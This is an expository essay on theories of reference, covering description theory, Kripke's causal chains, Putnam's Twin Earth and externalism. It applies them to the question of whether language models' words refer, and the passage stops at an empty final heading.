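# Whether language models' words refer, and whether their internal states reveal what they are about

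## What does it mean for a word to refer?

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. "Napoleon" refers to a man, "Paris" to a city, and "water" to a liquid. Whether a sentence is true depends on what its words refer to. "Napoleon lost at Waterloo" is about one particular man because its first word refers to him, and it is true because of what happened to him. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about what establishes this relation. The argument now extends to language models, the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model trained only on text can write a sentence about Napoleon, but it is not obvious whether the name in that sentence refers to the man or only looks like a name that does. It is also not obvious whether someone could find out whom the sentence is about by inspecting the model's internal states. Both questions depend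 on what reference requires, and philosophers worked out most of the relevant theory around 1970, with human speakers in mind.

What a word stands for can differ from what a speaker means to pick out by using it. Saul Kripke separated these two relations in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*, with an example. Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." The semantic referent of the name is Jones, because "Jones" is his name and neither person uses it as a name for anyone else. The speaker's referent is Smith, the man they are trying to talk about. Kripke later defined the speaker's referent as the object that the speaker wishes to talk about on a given occasion and believes to be the semantic referent. Andrea Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*,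 quotes that definition and doubts that it describes a second kind of reference. Someone who means to email Ann but emails Carl by mistake has failed to email Ann, and we don't add a second sense of "email" in which he succeeded. Bianchi thinks we should treat "refer" the same way.

Speaker reference is defined in terms of a wish and a belief, so anything that lacks wishes and beliefs has no speaker's referents. The definition of semantic reference does not explicitly require either. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) therefore ask only whether a model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model itself does.

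A word also differs from the sounds and marks that carry it. Someone who shouts "Help! Help!" utters one word twice. Logicians usually treat the word as an abstract shape and each mark on paper as a copy of it. David Kaplan's *Words* (1990) proposed instead that a word is something people pass on to one another, with a beginning and a history, and that it can change a good deal while remaining the same word. On his account, "color" and "colour" are one word with two spellings, while "base" meaning low and "base" meaning bottom are two words that look alike. If Kaplan is right, the origin of an inscription determines which word it is, and its shape does not. Mandelkern and Linzen avoid the issue by using "word" for any string of symbols of the familiar sort, meaningful or not, so that nobody need dispute that models produce words.

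### The description theory

John Stuart Mill thought of a name as a label with no descriptive meaning. Dartmouth may owe its name to its position at the mouth of the river Dart, but if the river changed course, people could still call the town "Dartmouth" without contradiction. Mill's view does not explain how a name comes to refer to its bearer. Nobody alive can point to Napoleon, so a speaker who is asked whom she means by "Napoleon" will probably give information about him, such as that he was emperor of the French and lost at Waterloo.

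Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell built the description theory on that reply. According to this theory, a name refers to whatever best fits the information that its user associates with it. This explains why it took astronomy to discover that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, since one name goes with "the star seen in the evening" and the other with "the star seen in the morning". It also accounts for doubts about whether Aristotle ever existed, which seem to be doubts about whether any one person did the things that the books report of him.

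Since speakers know different things about Aristotle, and no single fact about him seems indispensable, later philosophers, including John Searle, replaced the single description with a cluster of descriptions. Kripke restated the cluster theory precisely enough to test. In his version, a speaker associates each name with a set of properties she believes its bearer has, and she believes that one of them, or several together, belong to only one individual. If a single object has most of the properties, with the important ones counting more, the name refers to that object. Otherwise, it refers to nothing. Kripke added that the properties in any such theory must not presuppose the reference they are supposed to explain. For example, a person who decides to use "Glunk" for the man she calls "Glunk" has not picked anyone out.

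Some philosophers think the descriptions associated with a name give its meaning, while others think they only determine whom it refers to. Kripke rejected the claim about meaning because Aristotle could have had a different career and still been Aristotle. Challenging the claim about reference requires different arguments, and those are the ones that matter for language models.

### Kripke's counterexamples

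Many people who know the name "Feynman" can say only that he was a physicist or something similar. That description fits thousands of people, so on the description theory their uses of "Feynman" should refer to nobody in particular. Yet when one of them says that Feynman was born in New York, she says something true about Richard Feynman. Kripke thought that most people are in the same position with Cicero, because they know little about him except that he was a famous Roman orator. Even a description that fits only one person does not always help, because it can be circular. Plenty of people can say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, but when asked what that theory is, they can say only that it is Einstein's.

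A speaker may also associate a name with a description that fits exactly one person, but not the person named. Kurt Gödel is famous for proving that arithmetic is incomplete, and many people know nothing else about him. Kripke imagined that a man named Schmidt had actually written the proof, and that Gödel somehow got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. If the description theory were correct, people who know Gödel only by the proof would then be talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke judges that they would be talking about Gödel and believing something false about him.

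A name can refer to someone even when the speaker's beliefs about that person are false. Kripke had often heard people credit Einstein with inventing the atomic bomb. Someone who believes this has a false belief about Einstein, rather than a true belief about some weapons engineer. Sometimes nobody fits the description associated with a name. Biblical scholars who doubt that a fish ever swallowed a prophet may still hold that Jonah existed.

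Defenders of the description theory could say more cautiously that "Gödel" refers to the man to whom people commonly attribute the incompleteness proof. Kripke had two replies. First, common opinion may change without a particular speaker noticing. If everyone else came to credit the right man, a speaker who had missed the news would still be referring to Gödel when she expressed her outdated belief. Second, the proposal is circular. People attribute the proof to Gödel by saying "Gödel proved it", and this attributes the proof to him only if the name already refers to him.

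P. F. Strawson suggested that one speaker could borrow a name's reference from another. For example, by "Gödel" she might mean the man whom Joe calls "Gödel". But people can forget or misremember where they picked up a name. A speaker might have learned "Cicero" from people discussing the orator but now believe that she got it from Jones, who, unknown to her, uses it for a German spy. On Strawson's account, she refers to the spy. Kripke held that she refers to the orator, because she actually got the name from people discussing him.

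All this rests on judgements about what speakers would be talking about in various situations, some of them far-fetched, and not everyone agrees. *Kripke's Semantic Argument* (Chen Bo, 2018) concludes that the argument against the description theory fails. The Gödel case is probably easier to resist than the Feynman case, since a reader may not share Kripke's reaction to it. In cases like Feynman's, which are common, badly informed people use a name and others have no difficulty in taking them to be right or wrong about its bearer.

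### Naming and the chain of uses

In place of the theory, Kripke offered what he called a better picture. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends. Other people who meet the child or hear the talk pass the name on. A stranger who overhears "Feynman" in a marketplace can then use it to refer to Feynman, even if he doesn't know who said it and couldn't tell Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. A causal-historical chain, the series of uses running from the original naming to the stranger's own, connects his word to Feynman.

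The chain starts with what Kripke called an initial baptism, in which someone names a thing, usually in its presence. The namer can also pick out the thing by a description. If the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier named Neptune before anyone had seen it, he named it as the planet responsible for certain irregularities in the orbits of other planets. Later users of the name need not know that description.

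At each further link, the person who receives the name must intend, on learning it, to use it with the same reference as the person from whom she heard it. Kripke gives the example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon", likes it, and gives it to his pet aardvark. The man's use of the name is historically connected to the emperor, but it refers to the aardvark because he did not intend to keep the original reference. Something similar may explain why "Santa Claus", which may go back to a historical saint, probably does not refer to that saint when children use it now.

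Kripke conceded that these conditions do not add up to a full theory. He described a teacher who tells a class that George Smith squared the circle, using the first name that occurred to him, which happens to be his neighbour's. A causal chain leads from the pupils back to the neighbour, but it is doubtful that they now believe something about him. A name's reference can also change even if every speaker intends to keep it. Jessica Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, cites Gareth Evans's example of "Madagascar", a corrupted form of a name for part of the African mainland, which became the name of the island after Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors. Kripke also acknowledged that, because his condition requires an intention to keep a *reference*, it takes the notion of reference for granted and does not reduce it to anything simpler. The condition is awkward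 to apply to machines because it requires everyone who receives a name to have that intention.

### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

Hilary Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, argued that general words such as "water" and "elm" work in much the same way as names of people. His best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth, down to inhabitants who speak what sounds like English, except for the liquid in its lakes and taps. Instead of H2O, that liquid has a very complicated chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. Nobody could tell the two liquids apart in ordinary use.

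In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have discovered the difference. Oscar, on Earth, and his counterpart, on Twin Earth, could have had exactly the same feelings and inner monologue, and matching beliefs about what each called "water". Putnam argued that Oscar's word still applied to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ. The state of the speaker's mind therefore does not determine what the word applies to.

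Putnam holds that "water" on Earth already excluded XYZ in 1750, rather than covering both liquids until chemists narrowed it. His argument depends on how people explain such a word. They point at a sample and call it water, with the understanding that the word covers anything that is the same liquid as most of what their community has been calling "water". It may take decades of investigation to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. An Earth traveller who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would therefore have been mistaken, even though nobody could yet have corrected the mistake.

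*The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975), a longer version of the paper, distinguishes narrow psychological states, which a person could have even if nobody else existed, from wide ones. Jealousy is a wide state because a man cannot be jealous of his neighbour unless he has a neighbour. The two Oscars match in every narrow state. Philosophers similarly distinguish narrow content, which internal states fix by themselves, from wide content, which also depends on the environment. The thought experiment also applies to computer models that match internally.

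In his other example, Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. Even so, when he said "elm" he referred to elms, and when he said "beech" he referred to beeches. If he had pointed at an elm and called it a beech, he would have said something false. Putnam explained this by the "division of linguistic labor". A few people can test whether a ring is gold, and everyone else who uses the word "gold" relies on them. Using a word to mean whatever experts or earlier speakers mean by it is called deference. It played no part in the 1750 story, where there were no experts to defer to and the difference lay in the liquid itself.

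Kripke's and Putnam's arguments support externalism, the view that what words or thoughts are about depends partly on facts outside the person who has them. Externalism is now close to orthodoxy, though Chen's paper shows that the philosopher Sarah Sawyer overstated the agreement when she told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." Its wide acceptance explains why recent arguments about language models so often start from externalism instead of arguing for it.

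### Linguistic contact without epistemic contact

These cases show that a person can have linguistic contact with a thing without epistemic contact, though the description theory treated the two as one. A person has linguistic contact with a thing when she has a word that refers to it because her use of the word belongs to the right chain of uses. She has epistemic contact with the thing when she has information about it, or can recognise it or tell it from others. Putnam had linguistic contact with elms but could not pick one out in a park. A commuter, by contrast, may know a fellow passenger's face, coat and habits without having any name for him. Howard Wettstein calls the first situation "linguistic contact without cognitive contact", a phrase that the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Magic Prism* gives as the motto of his position. His example is a person who asks who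 Aristotle was. She may know almost nothing about Aristotle, but she must be referring to him to ask the question she wants answered.

Epistemic contact comes in degrees, and ordinary people who mention Feynman at least think of him as "a physicist". A community as a whole also needs some contact with what its words refer to. Putnam remarked that people could hardly use the word "elm" if nobody could recognise elms, and a namer is usually acquainted with what he names. But an individual speaker can rely on contact that other people have, or once had. Her ignorance of a thing is therefore poor evidence that her word fails to refer to it, and successful reference is poor evidence that she knows about the thing.

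Pepp's analysis helps with the further question of whether linguistic contact is also possible without *thought*. She finds two claims in Frege and Russell. The first is that a name, as someone uses it, refers to a thing because the speaker is thinking of that thing. The second is that nobody can think of a thing without some means of identifying it. Together, they imply that a speaker must be able to identify whatever she names. The Feynman case is evidence against that, but it doesn't show which of the two claims is wrong. Wettstein, Bianchi and Genoveva Martí reject the first. They hold that a shared practice of using names can secure reference whatever the speaker has in mind. Pepp keeps the first and rejects the second. She holds that the man in the marketplace is thinking of Feynman, although he could not identify him.

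Pepp mainly argues against Bianchi's proposal that a use of a name inherits its reference by repeating an earlier use. She imagines a woman who talks by playing back snippets of recorded speech. To say something about Bianchi the philosopher, the woman plays a snippet in which someone was talking about Bianchi the bicycle company. Her utterance refers to the philosopher, and what the recording originally referred to seems to make no difference. Pepp concludes that copying the sound of a name is not enough to preserve its reference. She allows an exception for something like the children's game of telephone, in which each player tries only to pass on a noise.

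The hardest case for Pepp is the person who hears "Cicero" for the first time and asks who Cicero was, since she seems to have only the name to go on. Pepp replies that hearing it has already made the person think of Cicero, even if she thinks only that she has never heard of him. If she had missed the name, she could have asked "Who was that?" and still have referred to Cicero, so the name cannot be what makes the reference possible. This is a good argument, but Pepp acknowledges that she still has to explain what makes a thought be about a thing, if not the ability to identify it, and she does not do so in this paper. Her opponents have to explain what makes an utterance part of a practice rather than something that only happens to resemble one. For a machine's words to refer, Pepp's account requires a thinker behind them, while the rival account requires that they have a place in a practice.

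### How a language model produces a word

Mandelkern and Linzen define a language model as a machine learning system trained to capture the statistical distribution of word sequences in a collection of texts. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an unusual surname may become three or four tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe the basic mechanism with a simpler network that computes credit scores. Each unit receives numbers from the previous layer through connections of different strengths, called weights, then applies a mathematical function and passes the result to the next layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models,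 the layers also mix in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" is different after "river" than after "savings". The vector the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation.

The model uses the final activation at the last token to compute a score z for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. After "The capital of France is", the model will put most of the probability on "Paris". A program picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. During training, the model predicts the next token at each point in an enormous amount of existing text, and an algorithm measures how little probability the model gave to the token that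 actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then usually train the model further on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and only the activations vary with the text.

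## Can words learned from text alone refer to things in the world?

A model trained only to predict tokens has never encountered a mathematician or an apple, and some researchers conclude from this that its words cannot refer to anything. Specialists disagree about the closely related question of understanding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds these systems, about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

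Sceptics argue that a language model's words do not refer because the model receives only form, meaning strings of symbols, and form does not fix reference. Nothing in the shape or order of symbols, they say, determines what the symbols stand for. "Gift", for example, means a present in English and poison in German, and the four letters do not show which.

Both premises are plausible for a model trained only on text, though the first is false of the many current models that also train on images. But the conclusion needs a third premise, that a word refers only if its reference is fixed by something its user has received and can use. Sceptics tend to leave this premise unstated. It would follow from the description theory, which makes reference depend on the information a speaker has, but Kripke's and Putnam's cases are reasons to reject that theory.

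### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument of this kind in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, and treat it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a person can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn this relation, however much text it has.

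In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is extremely good at detecting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that when A talked about ropes and nails. A may accept the reply, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are and has no useful answer.

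Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice, so the story doesn't reliably predict what a model will write. That doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about learning, because they limit it to systems that only predict strings, and developers train chatbots on more than raw text.

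Their second example is a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model never sees a program run. Bender and Koller admit that asking it for a program's output would be unfair, but say this is their point, since the code does not include information on how to execute it. Colleagues replied that GitHub also contains unit tests, short checks that state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a system could learn some meaning from these, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They probably conceded more than they intended, because a model that predicts text needs no special equipment to benefit from unit tests. Working out the right return value helps it predict the next token.

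All of this concerns what a model can learn. Whether its words refer is a different question, as Mandelkern and Linzen point out in a footnote. Like Putnam with his elms, the octopus lacks epistemic contact with coconuts, because it could not pick one out, but it may still have linguistic contact with them. Bender and Koller touch on this second question when they remark that the octopus's messages do not make sense and that A merely makes sense of them, but they offer no separate argument for this claim.

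### The ants, Luke and "Peano"

Mandelkern and Linzen reject the unstated premise. They adapt an example of Putnam's in which ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". A logic student sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but the student has said something false about Giuseppe Peano, because Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The student's word "Peano" must therefore refer to Peano.

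Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. His only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel, not Peano, and he cannot tell the two men apart. He cannot even safely assume that Peano's contemporaries called him by that name. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that both men were called "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and got their present names later. Even then, Luke would refer to Peano. His message differs from the ants' trail because his use of the name goes back, through the article and earlier writers, to Peano himself.

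Suppose a model trains on the same article and generates the same false sentence, so that it has received what Luke received. Mandelkern and Linzen describe a model's inputs as "forms with particular histories of referential use", and neither Luke nor the model needs access to those histories for them to matter. The premise that a model receives only form is therefore ambiguous. A model can detect only form, but the strings it receives are also copies of what people wrote about Peano.

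It doesn't follow that the model's word "Peano" refers to Peano, and Mandelkern and Linzen make "no claim to a decisive argument" that it does. They claim to have removed one reason for doubt. The remaining question is whether the model's use of the name goes back to Peano through the right kind of chain. Their earlier draft framed this as whether a model belongs to a linguistic community that uses the name for him. The published version puts the chain first and allows that a model's words might refer even if the model belongs to no such community.

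Their evidence for membership is that chatbots converse in apparently ordinary ways, which is weak evidence because the ants show that resembling ordinary language proves little. The way a model comes to produce the name is better evidence. If mathematicians had always written "Piano" instead, the model would write "Piano" too, whereas the ants would have left the same trail. The model's output is therefore causally connected to people's use of the name. But Kripke's example of an aardvark called "Napoleon" shows that a causal connection can exist without preserving reference, and many philosophers think a name keeps its reference only if its user intends it to.

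Mandelkern and Linzen also consider whether members of a community must be ready to draw the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". They see no special difficulty for models here, since models are best at learning connections among words.

The final example is an imaginary man called Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only link to the outside is a screen that shows him text and turns his brainwaves into messages. He gradually learns to use it well, and one day he writes that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Most people would probably say that Izzy has referred to Peano. The case is good evidence that reference does not require sensory contact with the world. It is weaker evidence about language models, because readers will assume that Izzy, as a person, has thoughts and means something by his messages.

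### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

A word's history may also be too coarse to determine what it refers to. Ostertag makes this objection in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) against what he calls naive externalism, the view that a word's natural history is enough to ground its reference. He acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse this view, but he thinks their optimism about models rests on it.

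Mandelkern and Linzen asked what makes "water" refer to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. They answered that the liquid in the word's history was H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Ostertag argues that such questions are always contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why P is true wants to know why P is true rather than Q. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he holds that a good answer must cite a difference between the two cases. His example is paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. If John has paresis and José and Maryan do not, we can explain the difference by saying that only John had untreated syphilis, even though most people with untreated syphilis never get paresis.

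By this standard, history explains why Earth's "water" refers to H2O rather than XYZ, because XYZ plays no part in the word's history on Earth. But it does not explain why "water" refers to H2O rather than *oxygen*. All the water that people ever drank, named or wrote about contained oxygen, so even going back to the original naming does not help.

Ostertag then tries to repair the explanation with deference. The community cannot defer to itself, so he turns to chemists. They are disposed to use the word "water" in the presence of H2O, but oxygen is present whenever H2O is. Counting only a disposition to use the word around pure samples might exclude oxygen, since chemists have no such habit with pure oxygen. But that is too strict, because a thirsty chemist will ask for a glass of water without expecting a pure sample. Ostertag's last version counts only what chemists say in scientific communication.

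His first objection is that ordinary speakers would have to defer to just the right subset of a chemist's remarks, and it is hard to see how they could do this without the beliefs and the ability to tell things apart that naive externalists leave out. His second is that chemists' own usage varies with the task, as the philosopher Michael Weisberg has argued. A chemist who wants more warm water for a water bath will accept H2O with an ordinary mix of isotopes, the heavier and lighter forms of each element. In an experiment sensitive to isotopes, her colleagues would interpret the same request differently.

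A causal history alone does not pick out one thing from everything that was present along the way. Ostertag therefore seems right to reject the view that "Why does 'water' refer to H2O?" is a complete question that the word's history answers. He argues that the history stops being an explanation once everyone realises that it also leads to oxygen.

However, this is a problem for a theory of reference, and it gives no special reason to doubt that models' words refer. Every step of Ostertag's argument concerns human speakers. In 1750, English speakers already used "water" to refer to H2O and not to oxygen, although nobody had isolated oxygen and no chemist could have told them the difference. If the gap in the history prevented a model's word from referring, it would have prevented theirs from referring too. Philosophers call the general difficulty the qua problem. Anyone who points at a thing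 to name it also points at its parts and surface, and something has to settle which of these she is naming. The problem also arises for names of people, since Peano's head was present whenever Peano was.

Putnam's account of naming by pointing, in a passage reprinted in *The Pragmatism Reader*, begins to explain why someone who points at a glass of water names the water and not the oxygen in it. The speaker gives the name to "this liquid", and the oxygen is part of the water's molecules, not itself a liquid. Whoever introduces the word therefore has to be thinking of liquids, which restores some of what naive externalism left out. But later speakers may not have to think of liquids for the word to refer when they use it.

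Models are therefore less able to refer than people only if each later user of a word has to contribute something that a model cannot. That contribution might be the intention to keep the word's reference, or fresh contact with the thing itself. Devitt (1998), in *Historical–causal theories*, holds that names are "multiply" grounded, meaning that people go on using a name in the presence of its bearer long after the first naming. People use "water" in the presence of water every day, and a text-only model never does. But Peano died in 1932, so a young logician who writes about him today has no more contact with him than the model has.

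### What else a chain might need

Many names have more than one bearer, which makes it harder to say which history determines what a name refers to. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise this problem against Cappelen and Dever's proposal that a system's term denotes the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Millions of people share the name "Muhammad", but a model has a single vector for it. That vector may have no single person as its dominant source, or the source may be a famous boxer, in which case the model refers to the boxer even when it is telling another Muhammad his credit score.

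Their description applies only to the vector that a model looks up at the start, before later layers mix in the context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT, an earlier language model, in which the activations for an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. Still, the credit-score case shows that the history of a spelling is not enough. An externalist needs the history of the particular use, including the bank record or customer's message that brought this Muhammad into the conversation.

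Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that a causal connection to text is too easy to obtain. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have one, and it would be silly to say that this model understands language. This is a fair objection to a theory of understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen's claim is about words. A model this simple would hardly ever write "Peano", but if an equally simple model had memorised a sentence about Peano and printed it, the name would plausibly refer to him, as it would in a photocopy. Søgaard suggests that chains of communication are the natural way to fix the reference of proper names, while a model's internal organisation matters more for words such as colour terms.

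Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, also accepts the appeal to history but finds it insufficient, because a chain leading back to a city does not explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas throughout a conversation. Rhee adds the "referential profile", which is all the descriptions, inferences, social uses and corrections through which people converge on the thing they are talking about. People build these profiles partly from perception and memory, but a model has only the traces these leave in language, so Rhee calls any reference it achieves derivative. The proposal helps explain why people so readily treat a chatbot as talking about Paris. It could not replace the causal chain, though, because Luke's profile for "Peano" fits Gödel better than Peano.

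### "Democracy", "I" and "here"

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, who look to the minds of speakers to explain how words refer. They argue first that the examples "Peano" and "water" suit a causal theory, but that most words are not like them. Every word has a history of use, but they doubt that the histories of "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" lead back to things in the world, and think they lead to concepts instead. An externalist could answer that "democracy" refers to a form of government and that people defer to others about it, much as they do about elms. But the causal theory is less helpful here, because nobody named democracy by pointing to a sample and the experts disagree about what counts as one.

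Words that depend on the speaker's situation are harder still. "I" normally refers to whoever is speaking, and "here" to the place where the speaker is. Baggio and Murphy ask where a language model is, and who "us" and "them" could be if the model has nobody in mind. A model's "I" cannot inherit its reference from the training text, because it would then refer to millions of strangers. Part of the trouble is that the speaker could be the model's weights, the copy running on a particular computer, or the character that the model is playing in a conversation. "Peano" doesn't have these problems, because it refers to the same man wherever someone uses it. Baggio and Murphy say that externalist reasoning applies to an "important but narrow" class of expressions.

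Later in the paper they reject even that. Following Strawson, they hold that people refer by using words, and that words themselves do not refer. On their view, Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, and the difference is what the reader assumes about the source. They point out that Luke's phone might have a virus. But if a reader found out that a virus had composed the message, she would conclude that she had been wrong to think Luke had told her something about Peano. She thinks the message's real origin matters, not only what she assumed about it.

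Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell English sentences. They see no philosophical lesson in such a model, even if it wrote as fluently as one trained on Wikipedia. An externalist can agree that this model's words would not refer, because no trail in the photographs has a history that leads to Peano. Their point about tokens is weaker. A program may split "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and "lessness" has no history as a word. But printers used to assemble names from single metal letters, and those names referred even though the individual letters did not.

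Baggio and Murphy do see a problem with denying that models' words refer. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, people want to be able to call the sentence false, however any particular reader interprets it. Baggio and Murphy therefore suggest that a model's output can be *about* whatever it would be about if a person had produced it. A summary of physics papers would be about electrons, and readers could check it, although neither the model nor its words would refer to electrons. For practical purposes, this gives people most of what they wanted from reference. It also seems to rely on reference indirectly, because the summary is about what people would be talking about if they used the same words.

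### Meaning without reference

The sceptical argument seems important partly because, as Mandelkern and Linzen say, nearly everyone agrees that meaning requires reference. Piantadosi and Hill dispute this in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). Words such as "justice" and "wit" have no obvious referent, and "aphid-sized accordion" makes sense although there are no such accordions. Even "postage stamp" does not seem to get its meaning from the stamps people have seen. People learn the term without considering every possible stamp, such as one made of clear glass, one larger than a house for very large parcels, or a pheromone used by intelligent ants.

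The imaginary stamps all have the same role: people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have it delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to others, such as payment and delivery, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. The equation f = ma is another example. It relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without quite defining them, and people can think with it even if they have only a vague idea of what the terms refer to.

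A model could learn such relations from text because the thinking of the people who wrote it followed them. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. On their account, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like. People who do not know that water is H2O also lack part of a concept, but nobody calls their word "water" meaningless.

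This is a good reply to the claim that models' words have no meaning, but it does not show that those words refer. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role. That is easier to accept for "justice" than for "Peano", since the main use of a name is to talk about its bearer. Piantadosi and Hill also say that a person who has the right relationships among concepts can determine a word's reference. Twin Earth is a counterexample, since the two Oscars share those relationships but use "water" to refer to different liquids.

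Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that relations can supply even meaning. The word "and" looks like the best case for conceptual role theory, because two rules seem to cover its use. One may infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and either part from "A and B". But an AND gate, an electronic component whose output is on only when both of its inputs are on, has the same structure, and it may mean nothing and just be part of an electrical panel. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's "and" expresses conjunction only if the phrases on either side already have content. Piantadosi and Hill had already said that a symbol for "and" gets its meaning from its interactions with other symbols, such as "true" and "false". A model's "and" interacts with the model's whole vocabulary, which rules out many of the interpretations that would fit a single gate, though not all of them if Putnam is right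 about Twin Earth.

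## Does a word need a speaker's intention in order to refer?

Kripke required anyone who learns a name from someone else to intend, when learning it, to use it with the same reference. Many philosophers assume that language models have no intentions. If they are right, and Kripke's condition has no exceptions, the chain of uses that starts with Peano ends with the last person who wrote about him, and a model's "Peano" refers to nobody.

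Not everyone accepts the assumption that language models lack intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well, and some philosophers cite the names that models invent as evidence that models meet this condition. Most participants in the debate set that possibility aside and ask whether a model's words could refer even if the model intended nothing.

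A speaker learns the name "Feynman" once and may then use it for years. Kripke's wording requires an intention only when the speaker learns the name, but some philosophers, including Searle, also require one at every later use. For a model, learning a name corresponds roughly to training, and using it corresponds to generating text.

Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, separates several things that requiring a speaker's intention could mean. The speaker might need to have a particular person in mind, such as Obama, and intend "Obama" to refer to him. The speaker might need only a general intention to refer to whomever other people use the name for. Or the speaker might need neither intention, as long as they don't intend to use the name differently from others.

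Koch denies that a speaker must have an intention about a particular person, because this seems to require her to know who that person is, and the causal theory says she need not know. Koch thinks later uses of a name don't require even the general intention, since people mostly use names automatically. It is enough that they don't intend to depart from the usual reference.

That condition would be far too weak on its own, since Putnam's ants don't intend to depart from anyone's usage either. Koch therefore also requires that a speaker who first acquires a name do something to ensure continuity between other people's past uses of it and the speaker's own future ones. People plausibly do this by forming the general intention.

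One objection is that a speaker's initial intention cannot settle what a name refers to, because she can decide to change what she means by it long after learning it. Koch agrees that a later decision can change the reference, but it does not follow that the speaker must decide again each time to keep it. Similarly, a bank customer can cancel a standing order whenever she likes without having to renew it every month.

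### Design in place of intention

Koch points out that Kripke introduced the intention to exclude cases like the aardvark called "Napoleon". People are free to give a name a new bearer, so whether a person continues an existing practice depends on what she intends. A model can't do this, in Koch's view, because its developers built it to apply words "in just the same way" as the texts it learned from. Its design preserves reference as intentions do in people, so its names refer to what they referred to in the training data. Koch assumes that models have no mental states, but his conclusion should be easier to reach if they do.

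This is a good argument, because it explains what the intention is for instead of just dropping it. But Koch's further claim that developers have built models so that aardvark cases cannot occur is too strong. A user can tell a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon and ask for a poem about him. The chatbot will write about an aardvark, although nearly every "Napoleon" in its training data was the emperor. Koch can allow for this, since he says that a chatbot could take over a name's reference from a user's message for the length of one chat. Still, the example shows that a model's design does not tie a name to a single practice. The model continues whichever practice the text it is given makes likely, and sometimes that text does not settle which practice to continue.

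Another possible objection is that training rewards a model for matching patterns of words, whereas Koch needs the model's design to preserve reference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the training text were also the same, a model trained on English* would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to statistical stand-ins for meaning and not to meaning itself.

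That seems right, but a model could still preserve meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because Carson's intentions gave the text its meaning and the copier did not alter the text much. A photocopier would copy a book in English* in exactly the same way. Unlike a photocopier, a model writes new sentences, which have no original whose meaning it could carry over. This is less of a problem for names, since a name can pass unchanged into a new sentence.

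### Green's alternative

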